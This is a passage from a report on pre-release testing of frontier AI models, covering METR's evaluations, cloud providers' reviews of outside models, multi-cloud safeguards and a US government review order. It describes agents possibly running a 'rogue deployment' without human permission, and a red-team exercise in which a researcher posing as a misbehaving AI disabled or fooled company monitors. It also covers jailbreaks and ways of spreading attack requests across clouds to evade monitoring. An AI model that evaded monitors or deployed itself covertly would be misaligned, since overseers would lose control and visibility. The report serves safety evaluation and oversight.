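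To assess capabilities, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. It also drew on the companies' accounts of how they used agents internally. To judge whether agents might attempt harm, it relied on real incidents and on what the companies' training rewarded, and gave little weight to benchmarks of good behaviour. This avoids part of the problem of models recognising tests, because agents doing real work have less reason to think they are being tested.

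METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the breadth of the evidence let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

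METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring depended on this kind of access, and an evaluator with only a connection to the model could not have run it. A researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models, which have to reason in writing on hard tasks, would find it very difficult to do the same.

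Access has since deepened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

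METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in the meantime, and it launched Fable 5.2 four days after the review came out. A periodic assessment can therefore be thorough and still arrive too late for a particular release. Outsiders may also see little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted, but readers can't check how well the missing evidence supports those conclusions.

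### The case for keeping a check at release

In its 2025 argument, METR accepts that testing at release can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or spreading knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, and considers it probably necessary though not sufficient. Release extends access from a few thousand employees, whom the company knows and can monitor, to anyone with an account. In the illustrative model, the first day of public use amounts to 50 two-week testing periods, and some of the people who find flaws that day won't report them.

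The safeguards for customers also need their own test, because staff may use a version without the public classifiers, and months of safe internal use would then be little evidence that those classifiers work. Other flaws exist only in the finished product. CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI had fixes in place within one business day, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. A short test for such flaws, with the right access, can be well worth delaying a release by a few days.

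Safeguards that eventually fail can still be useful if they work for a while. AISI calls the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it cheaply an "adaptation buffer". During that time, software companies can fix their products and governments can prepare. The buffer won't last, because developing a model of a given capability gets cheaper every year, but weak safeguards at launch could end it on the day of release.

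The two kinds of testing can follow different schedules. A developer can test for theft risk, hidden aims and dangerous capabilities during training and before wide internal use, then repeat the quicker tests on the final checkpoint. It can then spend most of the release window attacking the product customers will get. Because experts can still break safeguards within hours, two weeks may be long enough for several rounds of attack and repair, provided the developer's engineers are available.

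## What the cloud provider itself tests before offering a model

After a developer decides to release a model, each cloud provider has to decide whether to sell it, when, and on what terms. To offer the model on launch day, the provider must decide before then, so any tests of its own have to fit into the developer's schedule.

### What a provider can check

A cloud provider knows its own service better than the model's developer does. Its security staff can look for ways one customer might reach another's data and inspect the model's files. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft checks prominent models for malicious code, tampering and backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to get in). Microsoft accepts that no scan catches everything and tells customers to decide whether they trust a model's maker, as they would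 with any other outside software.

The provider can also measure how often a model produces harmful content and how much of it the provider's own filters catch. Microsoft applies default filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm to language models that it serves through an API. Customers can switch these filters off, and the filters don't run if a customer calls the model through certain other APIs. Such filters are a poor defence against technical questions about hacking or biology, so customers depend mainly on the developer's safeguards for those dangers.

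Legal staff must decide which rules bind customers and who enforces them. For example, anyone who uses a Grok model on Foundry must follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and Microsoft gives xAI the right to enforce it. Microsoft also makes customers responsible for choosing a suitable model and adding safeguards. A provider that finds a risk can therefore use the contract to pass part of it on to customers instead of delaying the listing.

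### Which policies cover other companies' models

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each published a framework for dangerous capabilities, but they wrote these frameworks for the models they build themselves.

| Provider | Framework for its own models | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Microsoft evaluates those it sells directly, and the makers usually validate the rest |
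| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Outside the framework's thresholds |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Google refers customers to each model's card |

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers five dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Only one of its triggers mentions other companies' models, and it applies when Microsoft fine-tunes such a model with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Microsoft could therefore host another developer's model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or fine-tune it with up to 10²⁶ operations, without reaching that trigger.

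Amazon's thresholds likewise apply to "an Amazon frontier model". It tests some of its own models in depth. Before releasing Nova Premier, AWS had internal and outside experts red-team it to see whether it would help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon staff also published a report on a smaller model, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026).

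Microsoft has the clearest published rule for outside models. It evaluates the "Direct from Azure" models, which it sells under its own terms, against its Responsible AI Standard. These include GPT and Grok models. The vast majority of the more than 1,900 models in its catalogue, including Claude, come from "partners and community" and are typically validated by their makers. The division depends on who sells the model, so a very capable model can be offered on Foundry without any promise that Microsoft has evaluated it. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a revised standard with separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, and for Microsoft's role in building or deploying them.

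Less is public about how Amazon and Google review other companies' models. Google Cloud refers customers to each model's model card. Anyone planning a launch should therefore ask each provider what it will test, which version of the model it needs and who can refuse to list the model.

### Microsoft's tests of GPT-5

More than 70 Microsoft experts red-teamed GPT-5 for several weeks before its launch on 7 August 2025, according to OpenAI's system card, which Chen quotes. They tested multiple checkpoints of gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, so OpenAI could still act on at least some of their findings before release. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI products, said the team found that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model, CyberScoop reported.

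The number of experts doesn't show how much testing they did. Seventy people working full-time for three weeks would work 8,400 hours, but if each spent only one day on the model, they would work 560. A flaw that takes 3,000 hours to find on average would turn up 94% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second. OpenAI counted more than 9,000 hours from over 400 external testers across all its GPT-5 red-teaming, or about 22 hours each. At that rate, Microsoft's team would have spent about 1,600 hours.

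Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest investor, as Chen points out, and it sells OpenAI's models. However skilled its testers were, a good result from them carries less weight than the same result from a tester with nothing to gain. Bird also compared the model only with OpenAI's other models.

It is hard for a provider to test for this long and still offer the model on launch day unless it gets the model early. In the worked schedule for a hypothetical launch, the developer's safeguards are ready on day 10 and the model launches on day 23. A provider that tested the complete system for three weeks would finish on day 31. To finish by launch day, it would have to start on day 2, before the safeguards were finished, and then test the final product in whatever time remained.

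### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed models through a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they established in 2021, according to Microsoft's statement for the UK's AI safety summit (Microsoft, 2023). When a model reached agreed capability thresholds, the board reviewed it before its first release or its use in another product. The review included searching for capabilities the companies didn't yet know about. The companies had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

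In April 2026, The New Yorker reported, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, that Microsoft had bypassed this board in 2022. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's summary of the report, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

Earlier reporting supports parts of this account. Semafor criticised Microsoft in 2023 for not initially disclosing that it had tested its chatbot in India. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into Bing. Neither article establishes whether the board had approved the test in India.

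Microsoft says dozens of its experts spent hundreds of hours looking for problems before the new Bing's public release, and that others had already red-teamed GPT-4 itself. This is compatible with The New Yorker's account, since a company can prepare carefully for a public launch and still skip the review of an earlier trial. The developer reportedly urged caution while Microsoft wanted the model for its own search engine, which reverses the usual picture of a cloud provider checking an eager developer.

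A joint board can't prevent this unless its approval is binding and both companies count small trials on real users as deployments. Today's equivalent would be a provider putting a new model into its own office software or coding assistant before finishing the safety review for cloud customers.

### Microsoft's caution over Grok 4

Microsoft was much more careful with xAI's Grok 4. Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, reports that Microsoft was preparing to offer the model when an existing version of the Grok chatbot posted pro-Hitler messages on X. xAI released Grok 4 days later, on 9 July 2025. Microsoft red-teamed it throughout July, and one of Warren's sources called some of the early results "very ugly". By 7 August, Microsoft was planning a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a general launch.

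Microsoft made Grok 4 available to general customers on Foundry at the end of September, almost twelve weeks after xAI released it, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Brings xAI's Grok 4 To Azure AI Foundry* (2025). In its launch post, Microsoft said it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month to "enhance responsible design" and that Grok 4 had gone through safety tests and compliance checks. Despite this caution, Microsoft was by then already selling two faster Grok 4 models and a Grok coding model on Foundry.

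Even after the extra time, Microsoft found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it evaluated and sold directly, according to *Grok 4* (2025), the model card that customers see on Foundry. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored worse on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft advised customers to use its content filters and run their own evaluations before putting the model into production.

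Microsoft gave similar warnings about later versions. The warning on the card for Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* names Grok 4.1 as the model Microsoft evaluated. Microsoft may have reused an earlier result or made a mistake, but a customer can't tell from the warning whether anyone repeated the tests on the newer model. Microsoft's *grok-4.3* called that model "less safe" than others Microsoft sells directly and reported significantly higher jailbreak success rates. Microsoft lists the model as a preview and now requires customers to use its filters and include a safety message in their instructions to the model, but it expects that these measures "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

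Microsoft's tests seem to have affected when and on what terms it sold Grok, but they didn't keep the model off its cloud. Warren's account suggests that the public scandal prompted much of Microsoft's caution, so a model with the same weaknesses but no scandal might have reached customers sooner.

### How fast providers list open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so a cloud provider doesn't need early access or a launch agreement. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Microsoft listed it nine days later, and Amazon followed the next day. Warren writes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, moved "with haste" to get engineers to test and deploy R1, and that this set a new standard of speed inside the company.

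Microsoft reported red-teaming, safety evaluations, automated tests of the model's behaviour and security reviews for R1, according to VPNCentral. If its testers had no access before the public release, this work took at most nine days. Nine days is enough for automated tests and some expert attacks, but leaves very little time to investigate a worrying result. Microsoft allowed much more time for Grok 4 after the early red-team reports.

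A cloud provider achieves less by refusing to list an open-weight model than by refusing a closed one, because anyone with suitable computers can run the open model elsewhere. Scanning the files and adding filters still protects the provider's customers, but it doesn't stop an attacker from downloading the weights and running them without filters.

### How good a check the provider is

A large cloud provider has several advantages over a small outside evaluator. It employs experienced red-teamers, has plenty of computing power and can learn from attacks on models already on its cloud. It can also refuse to sell the model, whereas METR or Apollo can only report what they find. Its reputation is also at stake, because business customers blame their supplier when something goes wrong. Providers can find serious problems. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026)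 reports that Amazon's researchers got Claude Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks.

But the provider has a conflict of interest, because it earns nothing from a model it doesn't list. The conflict is stronger when the provider also invests in the developer or sells it computing power. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and takes a cut of Claude's sales on Bedrock, and The Information reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to renting large amounts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips. Executives can also schedule a listing around a company event. According to Warren, Nadella pushed to add Grok 3 in time for Microsoft's developer conference in May 2025. Microsoft did so even though Musk was suing it, as GeekWire noted.

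A cloud provider that sells its own models also has a reason to be slow or harsh when testing a competitor's. Google sells Gemini alongside Claude, and Amazon sells Nova alongside both Claude and GPT. Either could treat a rival's model unfairly, and the rival would struggle to prove it. Developers may also be reluctant to give a competitor the access that makes testing most useful, such as a helpful-only version of the model or its full reasoning. A provider with close financial ties to the developer, as Microsoft had with OpenAI, is the most likely to get this access, but its favourable results are also the hardest to trust.

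Microsoft's Grok cards are better evidence of its reviewers' independence than its praise for GPT-5, because the cards include criticism that could reduce Microsoft's own sales. But Microsoft has much more money at stake in OpenAI than in Grok sales, so an equally blunt card for a new GPT model would be stronger evidence.

### When one cloud hesitates and another doesn't

Oracle began selling Grok 4 while Microsoft was still red-teaming it. *OCI Generative AI now supports xAI Grok 4* (2025) dates the model's availability on Oracle's cloud to 23 July 2025, two weeks after xAI's release and nearly ten weeks before Microsoft's general launch. The notice describes the model's abilities and doesn't mention safety tests. Microsoft's delay protected companies that buy only from Microsoft, but a company with an Oracle account could use the model in the meantime.

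Providers also differ in what they tell customers about the same model. Amazon added Grok 4.3 to Bedrock on 15 June 2026, according to AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS's documentation page, *Grok 4.3*, gives prices, regions and sample code, but no safety results or warning like Microsoft's. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* describes Grok 4.3 only as "a high-performance model from xAI". Amazon and Google may have tested the model without publishing the results, and either may use different safeguards from those Microsoft uses. Their customers may still find Microsoft's card worth reading if they want to know how easily Grok 4.3 can be jailbroken.

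When cloud providers publish their test results, customers can learn about flaws that their own provider missed. Suppose three clouds test a model independently, and each has a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw. If a cloud that finds the flaw declines to list the model without disclosing why, the model stays off all three only when all of them find it, which happens 12.5% of the time (0.5³). At least one cloud sells the flawed model the other 87.5% of the time. If each cloud publishes what it finds, customers of all three can learn about the flaw whenever at least one cloud finds it, which is also 87.5% of the time. Real providers use similar tests and tend to miss the same things, so the benefit of publishing would be smaller.

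Telling the developer about a problem before launch would help more, since a fix to the model reaches customers on every cloud. This requires that the provider get the model while the developer can still change it, and that the developer be willing to delay the launch. A provider that first gets the model on launch day can protect only its own customers, and must offer the model later than its competitors to do so.

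## Making one model ready on several clouds at once

Each cloud has its own chips, serving software, regions and customer controls, so a developer that wants to launch on all of them the same day has to prepare the same model several times. Safety tests apply to a model together with its safeguards, so if one cloud runs the model without a classifier or with a faulty server setting, the system card describes a different product from the one that cloud's customers use.

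### Who runs the model

The amount of work depends first on who operates the service. AWS runs both Claude and GPT models on Bedrock. Anthropic runs a second Claude service for AWS customers, while AWS handles its login, permissions and billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Microsoft Foundry offers Claude in two forms, and Anthropic operates both.

| Service | Who runs the model | When new features arrive |
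|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | When AWS adds them |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Usually the same day as on Anthropic's own API |
| Claude on Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Azure machines | Fewer models and features so far |
| Claude on Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure | Full set |
| GPT on Bedrock | AWS | When AWS adds them |

Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Customers who need a model that isn't there yet have to choose the version on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic aims to make the missing models available there over time, according to *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

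A service is easier to launch on time and to keep the same as the tested product when the developer runs it, because the developer can use its own software, classifiers and monitoring. But many businesses want the cloud provider to run the model, because this keeps the developer away from their data. The developer then has to hand over the safeguards along with the model and rely on the provider to operate them properly.

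### From the weights to the launch hour

The developer first sends the provider a copy of the weights. AWS installs each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer can't access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Every extra copy gives thieves another target. OpenAI tightened encryption and access controls for Astra's checkpoints in August, and those measures would have achieved little if a cloud provider had kept the same files less securely. The provider should also compare the file's digital fingerprint with the developer's to avoid installing an earlier checkpoint by mistake.

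Engineers next adapt the model to the cloud's chips and serving software. They may have to rewrite some of the calculations for a different type of chip, or store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Either change can slightly alter the model's output. Much of this work can start on an earlier checkpoint with the same design, because the engineers can swap in the final weights later.

The provider also has to reserve enough computing capacity for launch-day demand. AWS opened Fable 5 to customers gradually, and said at launch that access depended partly on how much an account already used Bedrock. Fable 5 also needed capacity for a second model, Opus 4.8, which answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. Claude Platform on AWS has separate capacity from Bedrock, so customers with access to both can switch if one is overloaded.

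Regions determine where the provider processes a customer's data. Bedrock can keep a request in one region, route it within an area such as the European Union, or send it to any suitable commercial region in the world. The strongest models often have the fewest routing options. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as available to a customer in Frankfurt with routing limited to Europe, but Fable 5.1 only with worldwide routing. A European bank that must keep its data in Europe therefore can't use Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, even though the model is "generally available" there.

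Features often arrive after the model. When AWS put GPT-5.6 on Bedrock in July, customers could reach it only through a newer access point. On 17 August AWS added a second one, which brought more APIs, cross-region routing and Bedrock's standard logs and usage metrics, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). The delay matters for safety as well as convenience, because businesses need records of their AI agents' prompts and responses to investigate incidents.

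### Checking that the copies behave alike

Copies of a model on two clouds could be equally capable and equally safe but give different answers, so engineers can't just check that the answers are identical. If rounding differences gave each token a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming out differently, the two copies would agree on an entire 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and after the first difference the rest of the answer may diverge completely.

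The useful comparison is between rates, such as how often each copy refuses harmful requests. Suppose the tested copy gives a harmful answer to 1% of a fixed set of attack prompts, and a fault raises the rate on one cloud to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, engineers would need about 2,300 prompts on each copy, which computers can run in hours. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 163,000 prompts on each.

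Rare faults are harder to catch. If a misconfigured server damages 1 answer in 10,000, a test with 2,300 prompts has only about a 21% chance of producing a damaged answer. The provider therefore has to keep comparing the copies after launch.

These tests should go through the same access point that customers will use, with every filter running. Comparing the models without their filters would miss a classifier that an engineer forgot to connect. Part of the expert red-teaming is also worth repeating on each cloud, particularly where customers can change the settings. There is little reason to repeat the dangerous-capability tests if the weights are identical and the automated comparison finds no difference.

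### Safeguards that have to travel with the model

Classifiers are the most obvious part of the product that a cloud could omit. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a cloud that served Fable 5 without its classifiers would in effect be selling Mythos 5 to everyone. OpenAI also sells one model with different safeguards. Amazon says OpenAI's Daybreak Blue service on Bedrock gives approved customers GPT-5.6 Sol with settings suited to defensive security work. An error in the account settings could therefore give ordinary customers the wrong safeguards, even if the model is unchanged.

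Some safeguards are part of the developer's own applications. On an OpenAI test of whether models use a computer safely, where lower scores are better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% alone and 4.3% with Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent that checks risky actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a much smaller improvement for Astra, from 2.4% to 1.8%. A business that calls Sol from its own software on Bedrock doesn't get Auto-review, so it has only the protection of Sol alone unless it builds a similar feature itself.

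Monitoring is harder to move to another cloud. For Astra, OpenAI introduced classifiers that read the model's reasoning and actions and stop work that appears unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review a paused action, while in OpenAI's API the task stops. OpenAI's launch post doesn't explain how this works on Azure or Bedrock, and neither does AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Bedrock customers don't have to share data with OpenAI, so AWS would probably have to run the monitor itself, and a planner should get written confirmation that it does.

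Account checks also have to match across clouds. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS can suspend a customer's access to a model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't answer questions about its use. The customer could still open an account on another cloud unless the companies share the names of suspended users. Approved-customer lists create a similar problem for models such as Mythos 5, because a customer rejected by one cloud could get access through another with weaker checks.

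### The same 30 days, but different readers

Anthropic requires data from its strongest models to be kept for 30 days because some misuse can be seen only across many requests. An attacker might split a cyberattack into small tasks that each look harmless, then spread them over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the rule applies on every cloud, but who keeps the data and who may read it depends on the service.

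| Model and service | What is kept | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on Bedrock, at launch in June | All requests and answers, for 30 days | AWS, which could share them with Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, under later rules | All requests and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Fable models on Claude Platform on AWS | All requests and answers, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Only what a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | AWS |
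| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | – |

The launch terms for Fable 5 broke with Bedrock's practice of keeping data from every model within AWS, which had helped companies get the service through legal and security reviews, InfoQ (2026) reported. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that "the neutrality is gone".

AWS later changed the arrangement so that it keeps the data itself and its own staff may review requests that a classifier flags. Anthropic doesn't receive the content, and the old data-sharing setting no longer shares anything, according to AWS's *Data retention*. If a customer has chosen to keep no data, Bedrock returns an error for requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 instead of running the model without the safeguard. This is a good design for a safety control because a wrong setting doesn't lead to an unmonitored session.

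The new arrangement is better for customers' privacy, but it may make some attacks harder to detect. If each cloud's monitor raises an alarm when it connects ten suspicious requests, an attacker could avoid detection by splitting twelve requests evenly across three clouds. To catch this attacker, the companies would have to share warning signs, though not necessarily the full text of the requests. Also, Anthropic requires at least 30 days and AWS promises no more than 30, so only exactly 30 days satisfies both rules.

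Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system for keeping monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, are exempt from retention when using Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. The classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can search these customers' past requests for an attack spread over several days. This leaves a gap in the defence, though Anthropic limits it by deciding who is eligible.

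The permanent system should close most of this gap. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promises equivalent controls on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. Automated systems will look for patterns over time, and warnings will go directly to the customer's staff. This should work well against stolen passwords or a rogue employee, but will work less well if the people who receive the warnings are the ones misusing the model.

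### Switching a model off everywhere

A developer also needs a way to stop its model on every cloud. On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, three days after launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order, effective immediately, at 5:21 pm. Anthropic can stop a model directly on a service it runs itself, but on Bedrock it depends on AWS to do so because it can't enter the account that holds the model.

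The contract should state who can order a shutdown, how quickly the provider must carry it out and who is on call at night. The companies should rehearse a shutdown before launch, including what happens to long tasks already under way, because stopping an agent halfway through a database change could itself cause damage.

Safeguard updates need the same coordination. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the bypass behind the order. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic gave 1 July as the date for its own products but promised only to restore the model on the three clouds "as quickly as possible". If a developer updates a classifier on a model that is still running, attackers can keep using the old weakness on whichever cloud gets the update last. Keeping Fable 5 off each cloud until its new classifier was ready avoided this common danger.

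### How far behind each cloud was

The table counts days from the developer's own release to the first availability on each cloud. A dash means the sources give no date.

| Model | Developer's release | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 1 Jun (88 days) | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 1 Jun (39 days), after a possible preview from 28 Apr | – | – |
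| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | Same day | Same day | Same day |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 Jul 2026 (broad release) | 13 Jul (4 days) | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | Same day | Available, date not given | Available, date not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 (selected organisations) | 8 Sep (5 days) | Same day, limited access | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | Available, date not given | Same day | Available, date not given |

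It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 was in the Bedrock preview on the first day. Amazon promised "the latest OpenAI models" in its 28 April announcement but didn't name a version. GPT-5.5, released five days earlier, fits that description, but the first announcement to name it is AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026), dated 1 June. The long waits for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are also weak evidence about the engineering involved, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft kept both models off Bedrock until 27 April.

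Sources also give different dates for GPT-5.6's arrival on Bedrock. Amazon's news page gives 9 July, the day of OpenAI's broad release. AWS's model card, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, gives 13 July, as does Classmethod's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna Are Now Supported* (2026), an engineer's account of trying the models, published on 14 July. Two sources with a specific launch date are more convincing than one entry on a news page, so Bedrock customers probably waited four days. Azure could therefore have had a short head start, which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft allows.

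Microsoft began offering Astra to participating customers on launch day. OpenAI had planned from the start to add the clouds "over the coming days", so the wait for Astra on Bedrock wasn't necessarily a delay.

A model can also reach some regions and customers well after its launch date. On launch day, AWS offered Fable 5 on Bedrock in only two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. AWS first offered GPT-5.5 in Ohio and added Northern Virginia on 11 June, according to AWS (2026). Two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, arrived on AWS's separate cloud for US government customers on 24 August, 46 days after OpenAI's broad release. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) doesn't include Sol, the strongest of the three.

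### What a shared date does to testing

A shared launch date could give testers more time with the final version of the model. Each cloud needs the final weights some days before launch, so the developer would have to choose a checkpoint earlier.

Preparing the clouds gives testers extra time only if it takes longer than testing and writing up. In the worked schedule for a hypothetical launch, a new checkpoint arrives on day 12 and the model launches on day 28, after 16 days of testing and writing up. If each cloud needs 10 days with the final weights, all of them are ready by day 22, and the developer can still freeze the checkpoint on day 12. If one cloud needs 20 days, the developer has to freeze the checkpoint by day 8 to launch on day 28, which gives testers four extra days.

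A shared date can also make it harder to delay a launch late in the schedule. The developer has to call off several announcements at once, and each provider may have reserved expensive computers that would sit idle. Engineering delays also become more likely. If three clouds each have an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three will be ready is only 73% (0.9³). A late cloud may give testers a few extra days, but nobody can plan for them, and managers may already have moved the testers to the next model.

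There is very little public evidence for an earlier freeze. None of the companies has published the date a cloud received the final weights of these models. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 shows that the safeguards, at least, weren't settled early. In the month before launch, the company reassigned staff to double the number of people working on the cyber safeguards, and testers spent thousands of hours attacking them in the final weeks. The weights may have been fixed by then, but major work on the rest of the product continued despite a launch date shared with three clouds.

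There is somewhat better evidence that companies are reluctant to move a shared date. AWS launched Fable 5 on time, but in only two regions, with gradual access and no web console setting for the data sharing that customers had to accept. It corrected the model's name in its sample code later that day. Anthropic required the data sharing as a safety measure, so Securosis went too far when it noted that AWS's announcement came within minutes of Anthropic's and concluded that speed had taken priority over security. But the companies chose to launch with an arrangement that many customers disliked, and then replace it, instead of waiting until they had a better one.

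The evidence leans towards the second effect, that a shared date makes delay more costly, but it doesn't show that Anthropic cut any safety test of Fable 5 to meet the date. The visible compromises were in regions, features and data terms, which are the easiest parts for a company to finish after launch. They are also the easiest for outsiders to see, whereas a shortened safety test would be much harder to detect.

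A developer could avoid the problem by preparing every cloud for the same day but opening each one only after it has passed its own checks on outputs, classifiers, monitoring and shutdown. If one cloud fails, the others can go ahead. GPT-5.6 and Astra reached Bedrock four and five days after OpenAI's own release, and there is no sign that OpenAI lost much business as a result. OpenAI has less freedom than Anthropic to stagger releases this way, because its contract normally requires Azure to come first, so a failed check on Azure could hold up the other clouds as well.

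## Government review and legal duties before release

Governments can add more dates to a launch schedule. The US federal government asks developers for access to their strongest models before release, but no general law requires them to give it. The European Union and California require developers to report on a model's risks, mostly by the day of release, and New York will do the same from January 2027. None of these rules requires a developer to get a licence before launch.

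### What the US executive order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a procedure with four parts:

- Federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold on it.
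- A developer asks the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
- The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
- The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

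The benchmark measures only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was a mediocre hacker would not be covered.

Developers take part voluntarily and can refuse access. The order rules out using this procedure to create a compulsory licence or clearance. It also gives nobody a right they could enforce in court, so a developer can't sue under the order if officials take 45 days instead of 30. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order doesn't specify what happens to developers who refuse, so agencies could create incentives.

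An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Trump pulled it on 21 May after reportedly worrying that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter. Some industry officials had pushed for only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least eleven flagship models between January and 9 November. If each had gone through a full 90-day review, officials would have had about three under review at any time, compared with one under a 30-day limit. Anthropic has recently released a flagship every 58 days, so it would have had to submit each new model for a 90-day review about a month before releasing the previous one.

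### When the 30 days end

Published accounts differ on whether the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners or to the public. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* describes a review 30 days before full public release, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) refers to release "to wider audiences".

Under the order, developers give the government access up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted ...". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the same interpretation. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* concludes that public release can come more than 30 days after the government gets access, because it usually follows a period of partner access. Since 30 days is a maximum,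 a one-week review would also be consistent with the order.

The worked schedule for a hypothetical launch shows how much the timing depends on the reading. The developer chooses its checkpoint on day 0 and, without government review, launches on day 23. In the scenario with review, the developer gives the government access on day 3, the review takes the full 30 days, and partners have the model for 13 days before everyone else.

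| | No review | 30 days before public release | 30 days before partner release (the order's text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access begins | – | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Partners get the model | – | Day 20 | Day 33 |
| General release | Day 23 | Day 33 | Day 46 |

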